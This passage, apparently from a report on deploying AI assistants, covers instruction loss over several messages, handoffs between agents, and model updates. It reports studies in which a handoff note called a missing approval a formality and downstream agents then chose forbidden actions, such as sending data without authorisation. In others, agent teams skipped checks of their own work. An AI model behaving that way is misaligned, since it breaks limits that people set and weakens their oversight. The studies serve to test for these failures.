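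When models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their scores were on average 39% lower than with the complete instruction. When they received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording did little harm. Scores fell because models guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early, and then relied on it too heavily. An inspector who first asks a model to "find damaged homes" and mentions flooding three messages later might still get a list of homes with damaged roofs.

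On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% when it received complete instructions and 59% when it received them in pieces. Repeating every piece in a final message raised the 59% to 77%. An inspector who has revised a request several times may therefore do better to start a new conversation and put everything in one message.

Follow-up studies in 2026 suggest that the problem is partly curable:

- *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a drop of at least 31% in small open models, then trained them to recover 75% to 100% of the loss.
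- *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objected that the simulated users never corrected a model's wrong assumptions, as a real person might. It recovered much of the loss by rewriting the users' messages.
- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested answers to questions, with and without document search. Without search, spreading the pieces over several messages cost only 1.5 points compared with giving them together.

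The size of the drop depends on the task and the model, and results from small models are a poor guide to Fable 5.2. The loss view can explain why a full restatement helps. But the models also filled the gaps with their own assumptions and worked on the resulting version, which is closer to the view that specialists remake the task.

### Agents that delegate to agents

Anthropic's product page describes Fable 5.2 as able to coordinate hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents, each working on part of a job. A single request can therefore involve more handoffs than most human organisations would attempt. Small risks at each handoff could compound, as in Pressman and Wildavsky's count of clearances, although copies of one model aren't independent and may all follow a rule or all break it.

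*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Li and Wang on rules for financial work. A single agent kept all the relevant policy facts. In a test with a fairly small model, 85% of the facts disappeared or grew weaker when a lead agent passed the work to subagents.

Even when a requirement is passed on, the recipient may not treat it as binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a reviewing agent business requests that lacked something essential, such as approval to send a summary to another company, and the agent identified the problem. A model then wrote a handoff note, and another agent chose an action based on the note without seeing the full policy. In one example, the note mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the last agent asked to send the summary.

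The main experiment covered 1,296 episodes. When the note stated the requirement in full, the last agent never chose a forbidden action. When the note left the problem for somebody else to settle, the requirement lost its force in 77% of episodes and the agent chose a forbidden action in 61%. After several rounds of summarising, those figures were 97% and 32%. The researchers designed these conditions to stress-test the handoff, so the rates don't show how often it fails in ordinary use.

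They also tried repairing the notes. Without repair, 81% of episodes ended in a forbidden action. Adding the fact that approval was missing reduced this only to 73%, but adding a label marking the problem as a reason to stop reduced it to zero. This favours the loss view's remedy, as long as the record includes what a fact requires the next party to do.

In another test, Sun and colleagues left the notes unchanged and prompted the last agent to check for authorisation. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, although 95% of the notes were still defective. A buyer who tested only the final action would have approved a system in which nearly all the handoff notes were defective.

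Teams of agents may also check less than a single agent would. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a sepsis classifier from 400 patient records. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all using the same model.

The classifier was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, where treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents had to choose between treating more patients with sepsis and staying within budget, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard.

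Teams caught fewer cases with each of the five models. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. So a buyer can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team that did well on one task will do well on another.

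On the sepsis task, agents in teams ran the finished classifier on real data less often, so they noticed fewer of its failures. They were also less likely to fix the failures they noticed. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team. The last column shows what share of that gain was associated with testing more and with noticing and fixing more failures.

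| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Share linked to checking |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 | 84% |
| A safety lead who may change any file | 26 | 76% |
| A written safety specification for everyone | 15 | 6% |
| Both the lead and the specification | 32 | 62% |

Group chat and mutual review didn't reliably help. The specification, the loss view's remedy, raised the score but did almost nothing to make agents check the whole system. Making one agent responsible for that check, and allowing it to work outside its own part, did more. This favours the view that operators need room to adapt the task.

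These agents shared a model and a goal, yet they often left possible harms to somebody else, as did the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed. Division of labour alone may therefore produce that pattern, even when the parties want the same thing. But the experiment used only Claude models. A buyer who cared most about the budget might also have preferred the teams' classifiers.

### Models that change after the buyer accepts them

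Some hospitals still used Epic's first sepsis model three years after its replacement came out. A licensed language model can change much faster. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, then suspended customers' access and later restored it, according to notices on its launch page. Fable 5.1 was out by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Fable 5.2 followed in November. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

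An integrator can specify a model version in its software and keep using it for as long as the provider offers it, but the assistant's answers could still change under the same model name. Anthropic, for example, revised Fable 5's biology safeguards after launch so that they would flag fewer harmless questions. Customers probably welcomed this. The view that the parties want different things still applies in a mild form, because a provider makes such decisions for all its customers at once and may not know what any one of them relies on.

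A better model can still break something a particular buyer needs. Suppose the storm agency tests its assistant on 300 past requests. The old version handles 270 correctly and the new one handles 280. The new version may have corrected 25 answers but gotten 15 wrong that the old one got right, including some that inspectors had learned to trust. The agency would see this only by comparing the two versions case by case.

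It should also run each case several times. In the 2025 experiment with piecemeal instructions, Laban and colleagues found a gap of about 50 points between a model's best and worst attempts at the same task. An assistant that handles a case correctly 80% of the time will usually pass a single test but pass ten in a row only 11% of the time.

Open-ended use limits testing more severely. If the assistant makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen requests, the agency can be about 95% confident that the assistant's error rate on such requests is below 1%. But suppose a tenth of next year's requests are of a new kind, such as questions about who qualifies for shelter, and the assistant gets half of them wrong. Its overall error rate would then be at least 5%, and the agency could not have predicted this from the original test.

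The agency could limit this risk by listing the permitted uses, which GSA hadn't done for its maintenance chatbot, and by regularly reading a sample of real requests to find new uses. Its test cases should include requests that conflict with the standing instructions and requests that lack a necessary detail, where the right response is a question. Inspectors should write some of these cases because they know local details, such as which streets flood.
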